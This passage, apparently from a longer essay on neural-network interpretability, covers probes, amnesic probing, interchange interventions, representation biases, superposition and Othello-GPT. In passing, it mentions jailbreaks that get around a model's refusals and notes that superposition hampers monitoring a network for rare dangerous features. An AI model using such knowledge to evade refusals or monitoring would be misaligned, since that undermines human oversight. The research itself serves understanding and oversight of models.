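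Much of this information came from ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors, the two scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8, still above chance and about equal. In an artificial version, networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information. Training pushes a network towards correct outputs but does little to remove irrelevant information while the network has spare capacity. The idle unit h3 in the three-unit network is a small example of this.

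### Removing a property

If a network uses a piece of information, removing it should make the network's predictions worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a layer's activations. The probe's weights define directions in activation space, and they remove the activations' components along those directions so that the probe no longer works. They repeat this with new probes trained on what remains, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of BERT on the altered activations and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

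Any damage to the activations might hurt the network's performance, whichever property is removed, so they also remove an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results of removing four of their six properties at the last layer. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right before removal | After removal | After random removal |
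|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Phrase starts are easy to decode, but removing them doesn't hurt performance. Removing the part of speech lowers performance by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowers it by fewer than 5. Across all six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe does and how much removal hurts, though six is a small sample. The largest drop, for grammatical relations, is the least informative, because it comes from removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layers, and removing as many at random does almost as much damage.

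In these runs, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 percent, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6. The loss fell mostly on grammatical words. Accuracy dropped from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In the sentences they inspected, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say". These results are more informative than a probe score because they show what the network used the information for.

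A null result is harder to interpret. Removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer did not affect BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words, but removing it from some middle layers reduced that accuracy, so BERT may use the information only before the last layer. The method can also leave some of a property's information in place, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. Probes on later layers sometimes recovered a property after its removal.

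The network may also have a second copy of the information. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and found 15 features that respond strongly to particular names. Removing one of them reduced the model's preference for the right name, as expected if the model uses it. Yet with all 15 removed at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98 percent of the prompts. The more selectively a feature responded to a name, the less it tended to influence the output (a correlation of −0.56). The study covers one small model on one task, but it shows that the most recognisable feature need not be the most important.

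So a drop in performance is decent evidence that the network uses the information if random removal does much less damage, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a more recent paper, makes this point about the simplest version of the method in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

### Swapping in another input's state

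Harding's three conditions for calling a pattern a representation were that it carries information, that the network uses that information, and that the pattern can misrepresent the input. Probes provide evidence about the first condition and removal about the second, but neither addresses the third. Interchange interventions address it by replacing the network's state with one from a different input. The new state is false of the current input, and researchers can check whether the network uses the false state.

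A blog post from Stanford explains the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps their sum in a group of units called L3, and then adds the third number.

1. Run the network on (1, 3, 5). It outputs 9.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). It outputs 15. Record the activations of L3, which should stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 3, 5) again, but replace the activations of L3 with the recorded ones.
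4. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now add 9 and 5 and output 14.

An output of 14 is wrong for both problems, but a network would produce it if it used 4 and 5 as the first two numbers and kept 5 as the third. Predicting this specific output makes the test much stronger than removal, which predicts only that the output will get worse. Other hypotheses about L3 predict other outputs, which the table gives for the recorded run and for a second one on (4, 5, 9).

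| What L3 carries | Output after swapping from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swapping from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |
| First number | 12 | 12 |
| Second number | 11 | 11 |
| Third number | 10 | 13 |
| First + second | 14 | 14 |
| First + third | 13 | 16 |
| Second + third | 12 | 15 |
| All three | 15 | 18 |

If the first swap had given 12, L3 might have carried either the first number or the sum of the other two, and the second swap would have shown which. One successful swap is therefore only some evidence for a hypothesis. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value in the hypothesis. If it does, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the hypothesis and on the network always have matching effects.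 A probe might still find the third number in L3, because the units there may correlate with it, but the swaps would show that the network doesn't take the number from there.

One study swapped internal states between inputs in two networks that judge how two sentences relate. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread." A logical procedure solves the task by comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step. A network based on BERT got 88.5 percent of the hardest test set right, and a recurrent network got 46.3 percent. The swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the logical procedure, but they revealed no such structure in the recurrent network. This difference explains why the BERT network succeeded where the recurrent network failed, although the rest of the BERT network's method remains unexplained.

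In practice, it is hard to know where to swap, because any group of units in any layer might hold the intermediate sum and there are far too many groups to test them all. The Stanford researchers used probes to pick promising candidates. This seems sensible, since a probe suggests where to look and the swap then tests whether the network uses the information those units hold.

### Interventions that mislead

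When researchers swap a whole group of units, the group at least receives activations that the network itself produced. But information is often spread over many units, so researchers also swap along a single direction, which changes a combination of units and leaves the rest of their activity unchanged. A small network shows how swapping along a direction can go wrong.

- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
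- y = 2·h2 + h3

For an input of 1, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For an input of 3, they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. The output depends on x only through h3. Suppose someone suspects that the network stores x in the sum of h1 and h2, which equals x for every input. To test this, they run the network on 1 and add 1 to both h1 and h2, which raises their sum to 3, its value for an input of 3. The hidden states become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 + 1 = 3, as the hypothesis predicts. The same method gives the predicted output for any pair of inputs.

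The hypothesis is still false. Nothing connects h1 to the output, and h2 is 0 on every ordinary input. The swap gave h2 a value it never has on ordinary inputs, which activated a path that the network otherwise never uses. Two further checks would reveal this. Setting h1 and h2 to zero doesn't change the output, and neither does swapping the full values of both units between runs, because h2 is 0 in both runs.

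Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 and argued that it occurs in real language models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that their definition of an illusion also covers explanations that everybody would want to keep, and that the illusions found in practice came from the way the directions had been trained and tested. Both sides accept the arithmetic above, but they disagree about how often it matters and whether a state that ordinary inputs never produce is enough to discredit an explanation.

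The same worry came up throughout the debate about attention. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights because otherwise the sum would shrink in a way that never happened in training. Jain and Wallace conceded that the network might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter built their rival networks largely to answer that problem. Every intervention changes what a network would otherwise have done, so researchers need to know whether the result is still informative about its normal behaviour. They can partly check this by comparing the altered activations with those that ordinary inputs produce.

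### What a successful swap establishes

Even a swap that avoids this problem can fit several hypotheses. Suppose L3 in the adding network passes every swap test for carrying the sum of the first two numbers. It might instead hold the two numbers separately, with a later layer adding them. Replacing the whole of L3 would have the same effect in both cases, for every pair of inputs. Telling the cases apart requires a different observation, such as whether (4, 5, 6) and (3, 6, 6) produce the same activations in L3.

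Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence allows. They use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate claims about correlations, claims about the effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer, since another concept in an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the intervention has that effect on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written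 to get around a model's refusals).

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. The sum hypothesis and the separate-numbers hypothesis form such a class if the only experiment is to replace the whole of L3. The class also depends on the data. If every text that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, swaps between those texts cannot show whether a direction carries sentiment or topic.

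They also hold that claims about particular cases are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For a neural network, the difficulty seems to lie in describing the change to be tested. Anyone with the weights can run the same prompt again with any change they like, and so find out what the model would have done if certain activations had been different. But to find out what it would have done if it had taken the request to be harmful, somebody must first establish which activations amount to taking it that way.

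The distinction between vehicle and content explains why better experiments don't remove this difficulty. In every swap, the vehicle, a set of numbers in L3, changes the output. "The sum of the first two numbers" is the interpreter's description of this set, justified by correctly predicting the results of many swaps. Under this description, L3 misrepresents the input after the swap in the example, because it carries 9 when the first two numbers add up to 4. But one could also describe L3 as carrying whatever amount the network is about to add to the third number, and under that description it is never wrong.

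The network's ordinary mistakes give a reason to prefer the sum description. Suppose the network sometimes answers 10 for (1, 3, 5), and L3 then has the activations it normally has when the first two numbers add up to 5. Under the sum description, the error is in the first addition. The other description fits the activations equally well, but under it L3 is correct, so it doesn't explain where the network went wrong.

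## Does the visible structure of a representation show how the network computes?

Interventions can test whether a state matters, but researchers first have to choose which state to test. They usually choose what stands out, such as the most active units, the directions along which activations vary most, or the clusters that appear in a plot. This works well if the prominent states are also the important ones, but in the three-unit network, the unused h3 accounts for 86 percent of the variance over the four binary inputs. However, h3 was designed to be unused, and training might not produce anything like it.

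### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on two tasks at once, with a separate output for each. Each input is a list of 32 binary digits. The easy task is to output the value of one particular digit, and the hard task is to output whether the sum of four other digits is odd. The remaining 27 digits are noise. By the end of training, the networks got both outputs right on inputs not used in training.

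The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, from which the network computes each answer with a single weighted sum. They measured how much of the variance in the layer's activations across inputs one could predict from each feature's value. According to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of this variance and the hard one about 5 percent. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

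Each feature determines one output, and the network is equally good at both outputs. Its behaviour therefore gives no reason to expect a tenfold gap.

### Where the gap comes from

The order of learning is part of the cause. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and a linear probe can recover it with at least 98 percent accuracy even before training. The share of variance that the easy feature explains then keeps growing, fastest while the network is improving on the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Features present in 10 percent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

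The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several encodings that are not equivalent. In a smaller version of the hard task, for example, a network has to report whether exactly one of two digits is 1. It could use one hidden unit for "at least one digit is 1" and another for "both are 1", and subtract the second from the first. Or it could use one unit for "only the first digit is 1" and another for "only the second is", and add them.

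| Digits | Encoding A: at least one, both | Encoding B: only the first, only the second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Encoding A doesn't record which digit was 1, and encoding B doesn't distinguish 0 0 from 1 1, so neither can be converted into the other without errors. In both encodings, the answer explains only a third of the variance in the two units, even though they do nothing except compute it. If a unit just copies a digit, that digit explains all of the unit's variance.

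To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance that the four relevant digits explain in any combination. When the network had learned both features together, the easy feature still explained far more variance. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more. The two causes together seem to account for most of the gap.

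The researchers found similar biases in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and in image classifiers, with some exceptions. Residual networks, one kind of image classifier, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour faster. In the small networks, one common optimizer combined with dropout (switching off random units during training) gave hard features a slight advantage by the end. In transformers, features that the model reported earlier in its output tended to explain more variance. These exceptions make the problem worse, because correcting for a bias requires knowing its direction.

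### What standard analyses miss

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. A plot of this network's activations along the top two shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature. Someone who saw only this plot might well conclude that the network only copies a digit. Lampinen and colleagues also computed the network's outputs from only the top components. With two components, the network was still perfect on the easy feature, but it was at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four.

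Representational similarity analysis compares networks by which inputs they represent similarly. Researchers measure the distance between activations for every pair of inputs, then correlate one network's list of distances with another's. This comparison can be very misleading, as encodings A and B show. A gives 0 1 and 1 0 identical states and puts 0 0 and 1 1 far apart, while B does the reverse. With squared distances, the correlation between the two lists is −1, the lowest possible value, even though the two networks compute the same function.

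The results from trained networks were less extreme but still misleading. A network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task were not particularly similar even to each other. Lampinen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that sparse autoencoders, the tool Munigety used to find name features, share this bias, because they are trained for accurate reconstruction and the features with the most variance contribute most to the reconstruction error.

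### The same function from different states

A short piece of algebra shows why the form of a representation can vary so freely. Take a network with two layers of weights and no squashing. The first weight matrix, W1, turns the input x into the hidden states h = W1·x, and the second, W2, turns those into the output y = W2·h. Now choose any invertible matrix R, which is one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Replace W1 with R·W1 and W2 with W2·R⁻¹. The new network computes

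(W2·R⁻¹)·(R·W1) = W2·(R⁻¹·R)·W1 = W2·W1.

The hidden states have changed from h to R·h, but the output is the same for every input. For example, suppose a network copies two independent binary digits, a and b, to two outputs, and each digit is 1 half the time. Here are four hidden layers it could have.

| Hidden states | How the outputs recover a and b | Variance explained by a | Variance explained by b |
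|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | directly | 50% | 50% |
| (10a, b) | divide the first state by 10 | 99% | 1% |
| (a, 10b) | divide the second state by 10 | 1% | 99% |
| (a + b, a − b) | half the sum, half the difference | 50% | 50% |

Either digit can account for nearly all the variance. In the last row, no single unit represents either digit. So a feature's share of the variance depends on how the network encodes it, which the function alone does not determine.

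Networks with nonlinear units have less freedom, because most choices of R would change what the units compute. But one can always add units whose outgoing weights are zero, like h3, without changing the network's output. If each unit passes on positive totals and turns negative ones into 0, as in many modern networks, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10.

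### Computing on encrypted data

A linear probe would find a and b in all four rows of the table, but Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system's states can be far harder to read. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting them first. Each step produces a new encrypted value, which decrypts to the value the unencrypted calculation would have at the same step.

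A toy machine could store each number n as the remainder when 3ⁿ is divided by 17. The numbers 1 to 8 then become 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11 and 16. To add two numbers, the machine multiplies their codes and again takes the remainder after dividing by 17. For 2 + 4, it multiplies 9 by 13 to get 117, which leaves a remainder of 15, the code for 6. Someone watching the machine would see 9, 13 and 15, and would have little reason to think it was adding 2 and 4.

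This code supports only addition and is easy to break. Fully homomorphic encryption schemes support any calculation made up of additions and multiplications, and are designed to resist attempts to recover the data. A system can therefore compute systematically with information that isn't straightforwardly visible in its states.

But the encrypted states still cause the result. Replacing the stored 15 with 16, the code for 8, changes the decrypted answer from 6 to 8. An interchange intervention would succeed here even though the stored values look meaningless.

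The case shows only what is possible. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that trained networks encrypt anything. They point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and think similar constraints may push both brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

### When the task fixes the representation

Many different hidden layers can give the same outputs, so something other than the outputs must determine which one a network ends up with. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived formulas for every pair of weight matrices that lets a two-layer linear network fit its training data as well as possible. In one example, where the network has to place items in a hierarchy, they found weights that give the correct outputs even though the items' hidden states, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant.

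Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. They call it task-agnostic if that similarity also depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights the network has, as in the elephant example. They then asked which demands on a network rule out task-agnostic representations.

Requiring the network to do well on new data doesn't favor any choice of R, because performance on a second dataset depends only on the product W2·W1, which is the same for every R. Requiring robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't favor one either, for the same reason. If the noise has variance σ², the expected error is (σ²/2)·‖W2·W1‖² plus a constant, where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries.

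Inflating a hidden state does, however, make the network less robust to noise in its weights. If a single hidden unit has an incoming weight of c and an outgoing weight of 1/c, the output equals the input. Small errors in the incoming weight are divided by c at the output, while small errors in the outgoing weight are multiplied by c. If both weights are equally noisy, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to c² + 1/c², which is 2 when c is 1 and about 100 when c is 10.

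Braun and colleagues prove that a whole network's expected error under suitably scaled weight noise depends on ‖W1·X‖² + ‖W2‖², where X contains the training inputs. The first term is the total squared size of the hidden activations, and the second is that of the outgoing weights. The networks most robust to weight noise are those that minimise this sum, and they all have task-specific representations.

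This result gives limited support to people who read meaning into hidden states. It determines the similarities between inputs but not what each unit carries, since rotating the hidden states can change what the units carry while leaving every similarity the same. It also doesn't help with the hard feature, because no linear network can compute whether a sum is odd. And it describes the most robust networks without showing that training finds them. Braun and colleagues suggest that methods that keep weights small steer training toward such networks, which could be one reason separately trained networks often end up with similar representations.

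They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Starting from small weights gave it a task-specific representation. They then adjusted the weights until the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's answer for any training image. So nonlinear networks can also give the same answers with very different representations, although finding the elephants took a deliberate search. In related tests, performance fell faster in networks with rescaled or superfluous units than in the originals when noise was added to the weights, as the linear theory suggests.

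### Two networks that draw the same skull

Ordinary training may still produce disorganised representations, in less whimsical ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones would reproduce. Each image comes from its own small network, which takes the position of one pixel and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel shows its behaviour on every possible input. Researchers can also draw each hidden unit's activations as an image.

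Kumar and colleagues made the second network by taking the first one's architecture, with its layers rearranged into a standard form, and giving it new random weights. They trained it by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, until it drew the same skull. The two outputs look identical, but the hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the output.

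The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorts the image without altering any recognisable part.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations in both large and small models.

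A matrix like R can scramble a tidy set of states, so the trained skull network could be as orderly as the evolved one in different coordinates. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by looking at the principal components and by changing many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from networks that each draw a single image, and the paper analyses only three of these images in depth. People judged by eye whether a change was meaningful. The researchers chose which weight changes to show, although they tried to present both networks at their best and released the full set. The networks also differ in more than the use of gradient descent, because people guided the evolution without aiming at a skull. Kumar and colleagues think this history matters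 because symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything resembling a face, so later details could build on it. This fits the finding of Lampinen and colleagues that learning order affects representations.

Changing a weight shows what a slightly different network would draw, not how the current network draws the skull. A record of the trained network's states would be as faithful as a record of the evolved network's. But the trained network might have no state that we could identify as "the mouth", so an accurate explanation would probably be long and untidy.

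The difference does affect later training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained both kinds of network to open the skull's mouth and close it again, using only the pixels in one region. After 30 rounds, the rest of the evolved skull was largely intact, while the rest of the trained one had visibly degraded. When the target was an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, both kinds degraded badly.

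The mouth weight was not among the weights that changed most, so the evolved network was not simply moving it back and forth. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more. These experiments still use very small networks, but they rely on a measurable difference rather than a judgment about tidiness.

Gradient descent can produce less disordered representations. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. A network that draws a butterfly then developed visibly more regular hidden units. With the same method, a small transformer learned to generalise on division modulo 97 in about a twelfth of the steps it needed with a standard regulariser alone. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanistic understanding of fractured representations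 is still undeveloped.

### Evidence from larger models

For large models, Kumar and colleagues mostly offer hints from behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Such errors are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because a single mechanism could also be sensitive to irrelevant words. Their disappearance is also weak evidence of a unified mechanism, because the network trained to draw the skull was correct on every input without having one. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires examining how the models compute their answers internally.

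Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied a related question in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, using 46 image models and ten concepts. For the step from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each kind of image, they paired the most similar examples of two and three, then averaged the differences between their final-layer activations to get a direction for "one more". They then tested whether other pairs differed in the same direction more than random pairs did.

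Across all the concepts, such a direction was found within one kind of image in 99.1 percent of tests, but a direction from one kind carried over to another in only 52.2 percent. The carry-over rate was 99.3 percent for the difference between dogs and horses, but only 18.3 percent for the difference between dry and wet things. For the step from two to three, the direction carried over in 4 of 12 combinations in a model trained on labelled images, and in all 12 in CLIP, which learns from images paired with text.

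CLIP's success was modest, however. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, its directions for "one more" had an average alignment of 0.08 to 0.29 between kinds of image, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind. The alignment between kinds was reliably above chance, but CLIP does not represent "one more" in a single way. Models with clearer directions within each kind also tended to have directions that carried over better to other kinds, which is some evidence against the view that stronger models merely accumulate more fragments.

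The study supports a narrower claim than Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis. It shows that a direction found in one set of images may not represent the same concept in others, so a label such as "three" may not apply to them. But the study examined only final-layer activations, and two directions there could come from one shared mechanism or two separate ones. Sonthalia and colleagues leave mechanisms outside their scope.

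### Faint states can still cause outputs

These results are compatible with a network's states causing its output, and one experiment shows directly that even low-variance states can affect it. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between the activations when the hard feature was present and when it was absent, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This changed the network's answer about the hard feature on every test input, but changed its answers about the easy feature only when the multiple was extremely large. The corresponding change for the easy feature affected only the easy answers. Reversing the hard answers took a much smaller change than reversing the easy ones, so the network was more sensitive to changes in the hard feature, even though that feature had a tenth of the variance.

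A feature's prominence is still some evidence of how the network computes. The easy feature does control one of the outputs, so someone who noticed it first would have found part of the computation. Prominence can also influence what a network learns next. When the researchers trained new classifiers on these activations, with both features equally and strongly predictive of the right answer, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. But it is a mistake to infer that the most visible state matters most, or that a state nobody noticed does not matter.

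Ignoring variance would not solve the problem, because most directions in the network's last hidden layer don't affect its behaviour. The network has only two outputs, each a weighted sum of that layer, so at most two directions can affect them. Interventions can distinguish relevant directions from irrelevant ones, but Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers generally intervene on states they have already found with tools like principal components. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of others, making that feature look like the only mechanism.

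They recommend starting from a full description of the behaviour and looking for the states behind each part of it. This is easy for a network with two outputs, because we can see that the prominent direction controls only one of them and look for what controls the other. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of behaviours to check against.

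## Why can people not read the representations directly?

Even if researchers knew which internal states an output depended on, they would still only have lists of numbers. People cannot read these lists directly because there are too many numbers, a single number can mix several features, and the features may not match any human concept.

### Nine million numbers

GPT-2 small, the 2019 model that Munigety studied, is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers, and after each one it holds a list of 768 activations for every token (a word or part of a word) in its input. For 1,000 tokens, or a page or two of text, that makes

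12 × 768 × 1,000 = 9,216,000 activations.

When a 12-layer language model processes a 1,000-token text, its layers output about 9.2 million numbers. Reading one per second without a break would take 107 days. This count leaves out the numbers computed inside each layer. Every layer passes each token through 3,072 hidden units, which adds 36.9 million activations. The model also computes 144 sets of attention weights. Each token attends to itself and all earlier tokens, so each set contains 500,500 weights, which adds another 72 million numbers.

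The quantity of numbers is probably the least serious obstacle, though. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, and people take it in at a glance because a screen presents them in a form that suits human eyes. Even a few numbers can be hard to read, as the two hidden units of the symmetry detector showed. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the biological example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Scientists have mapped every connection in its nervous system, but the map has not been enough to understand the worm.

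### Three features in two units

Activations would be easier to read if each unit stood for one feature of the input. Some units do, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) reports that this seems to be rare in large language models. Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation for such units is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other.

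Elhage and colleagues studied this with a small network that compresses a list of features and then tries to recover it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, gives the formulas:

h = W·x and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Here x lists the features, h contains the hidden activations, and x′ is the recovered list. Wᵀ is the matrix W with rows and columns exchanged, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose b is 0 and the three features are Arabic text, a date and a bridge, each present (1) or absent (0). There are only two hidden units, so W gives the features directions 120 degrees apart.

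| Present in the input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered: Arabic, date, bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Bridge | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Arabic and date | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Date and bridge | −1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. The other two directions each pick up −0.5, which is called interference, and ReLU removes it. With two features present, the network recovers the right ones at half strength. With all three, the features cancel out, and the hidden state is the same as when none are present.

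Superposition therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The expected squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network that instead represented Arabic and dates with one unit each and left out bridges would have an expected squared error of p. If p is 0.1, superposition has the lower error, at 0.0165 against 0.1, but if p is 0.5, it is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5.

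Someone who looks at one unit at a time will struggle to read this code, because a value of −0.5 in unit 1 could mean a date or a bridge. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, which is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a network for something rare and dangerous. Training gives a feature its own dimension if that reduces the network's error, whether or not people care about the feature.

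Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. The hidden states (a + b, a − b) in the previous section mix two features even though there are two units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that units can become polysemantic incidentally, through noise or through training that favours sparse activations. Mixing also varies between layers. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), early layers tend to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers have some units dedicated to high-level features.

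Anyone who knows the three directions can read the toy network's states, except when too many features are present at once. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions in real networks, but they still have to work out what each direction stands for.

### Black and white, mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves such as F5, D6, C3. They used 20 million games of random legal moves as training data and gave the model no information about the board or the rules.

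The trained network's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate on the test games was 0.02 percent.

They then used probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly, while probes with a hidden layer did very well. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

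In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives each probe's percentage accuracy at its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
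| Linear | black, white, empty | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6 |

The new labels help because the player to move changes every turn. Suppose an activation is high whenever a disc is "mine". A high value then means a black disc when Black is about to move and a white disc when White is. Over a whole game, the activation is uncorrelated with colour, and a linear probe can't correct for whose turn it is. About 53 percent of squares are empty, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 76 percent of the time. The linear probes scored close to that. A nonlinear probe can combine "mine" with whose turn it is, so it probably worked out the colour that way.

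Both teams also checked that the network uses this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted illegal moves the network included and legal moves it missed as errors. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that could never arise in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

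Nanda and colleagues simply added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. So these labels made the board easy to edit as well as to read.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. "Black" and "white" seem like the natural labels to someone looking at a board, but the rules treat the two players alike, so a network that predicts legal moves only needs to distinguish the mover's discs from the opponent's. They also found an unexpected direction for discs that had just been flipped, and subtracting it changed the network's predicted moves largely as it should.

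Later work supports the main result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

Even so, the board state doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the full board could. Changing the board state still changed the moves in these late positions, so the network may combine the board with simpler shortcuts.

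### When a state matches a person's concept

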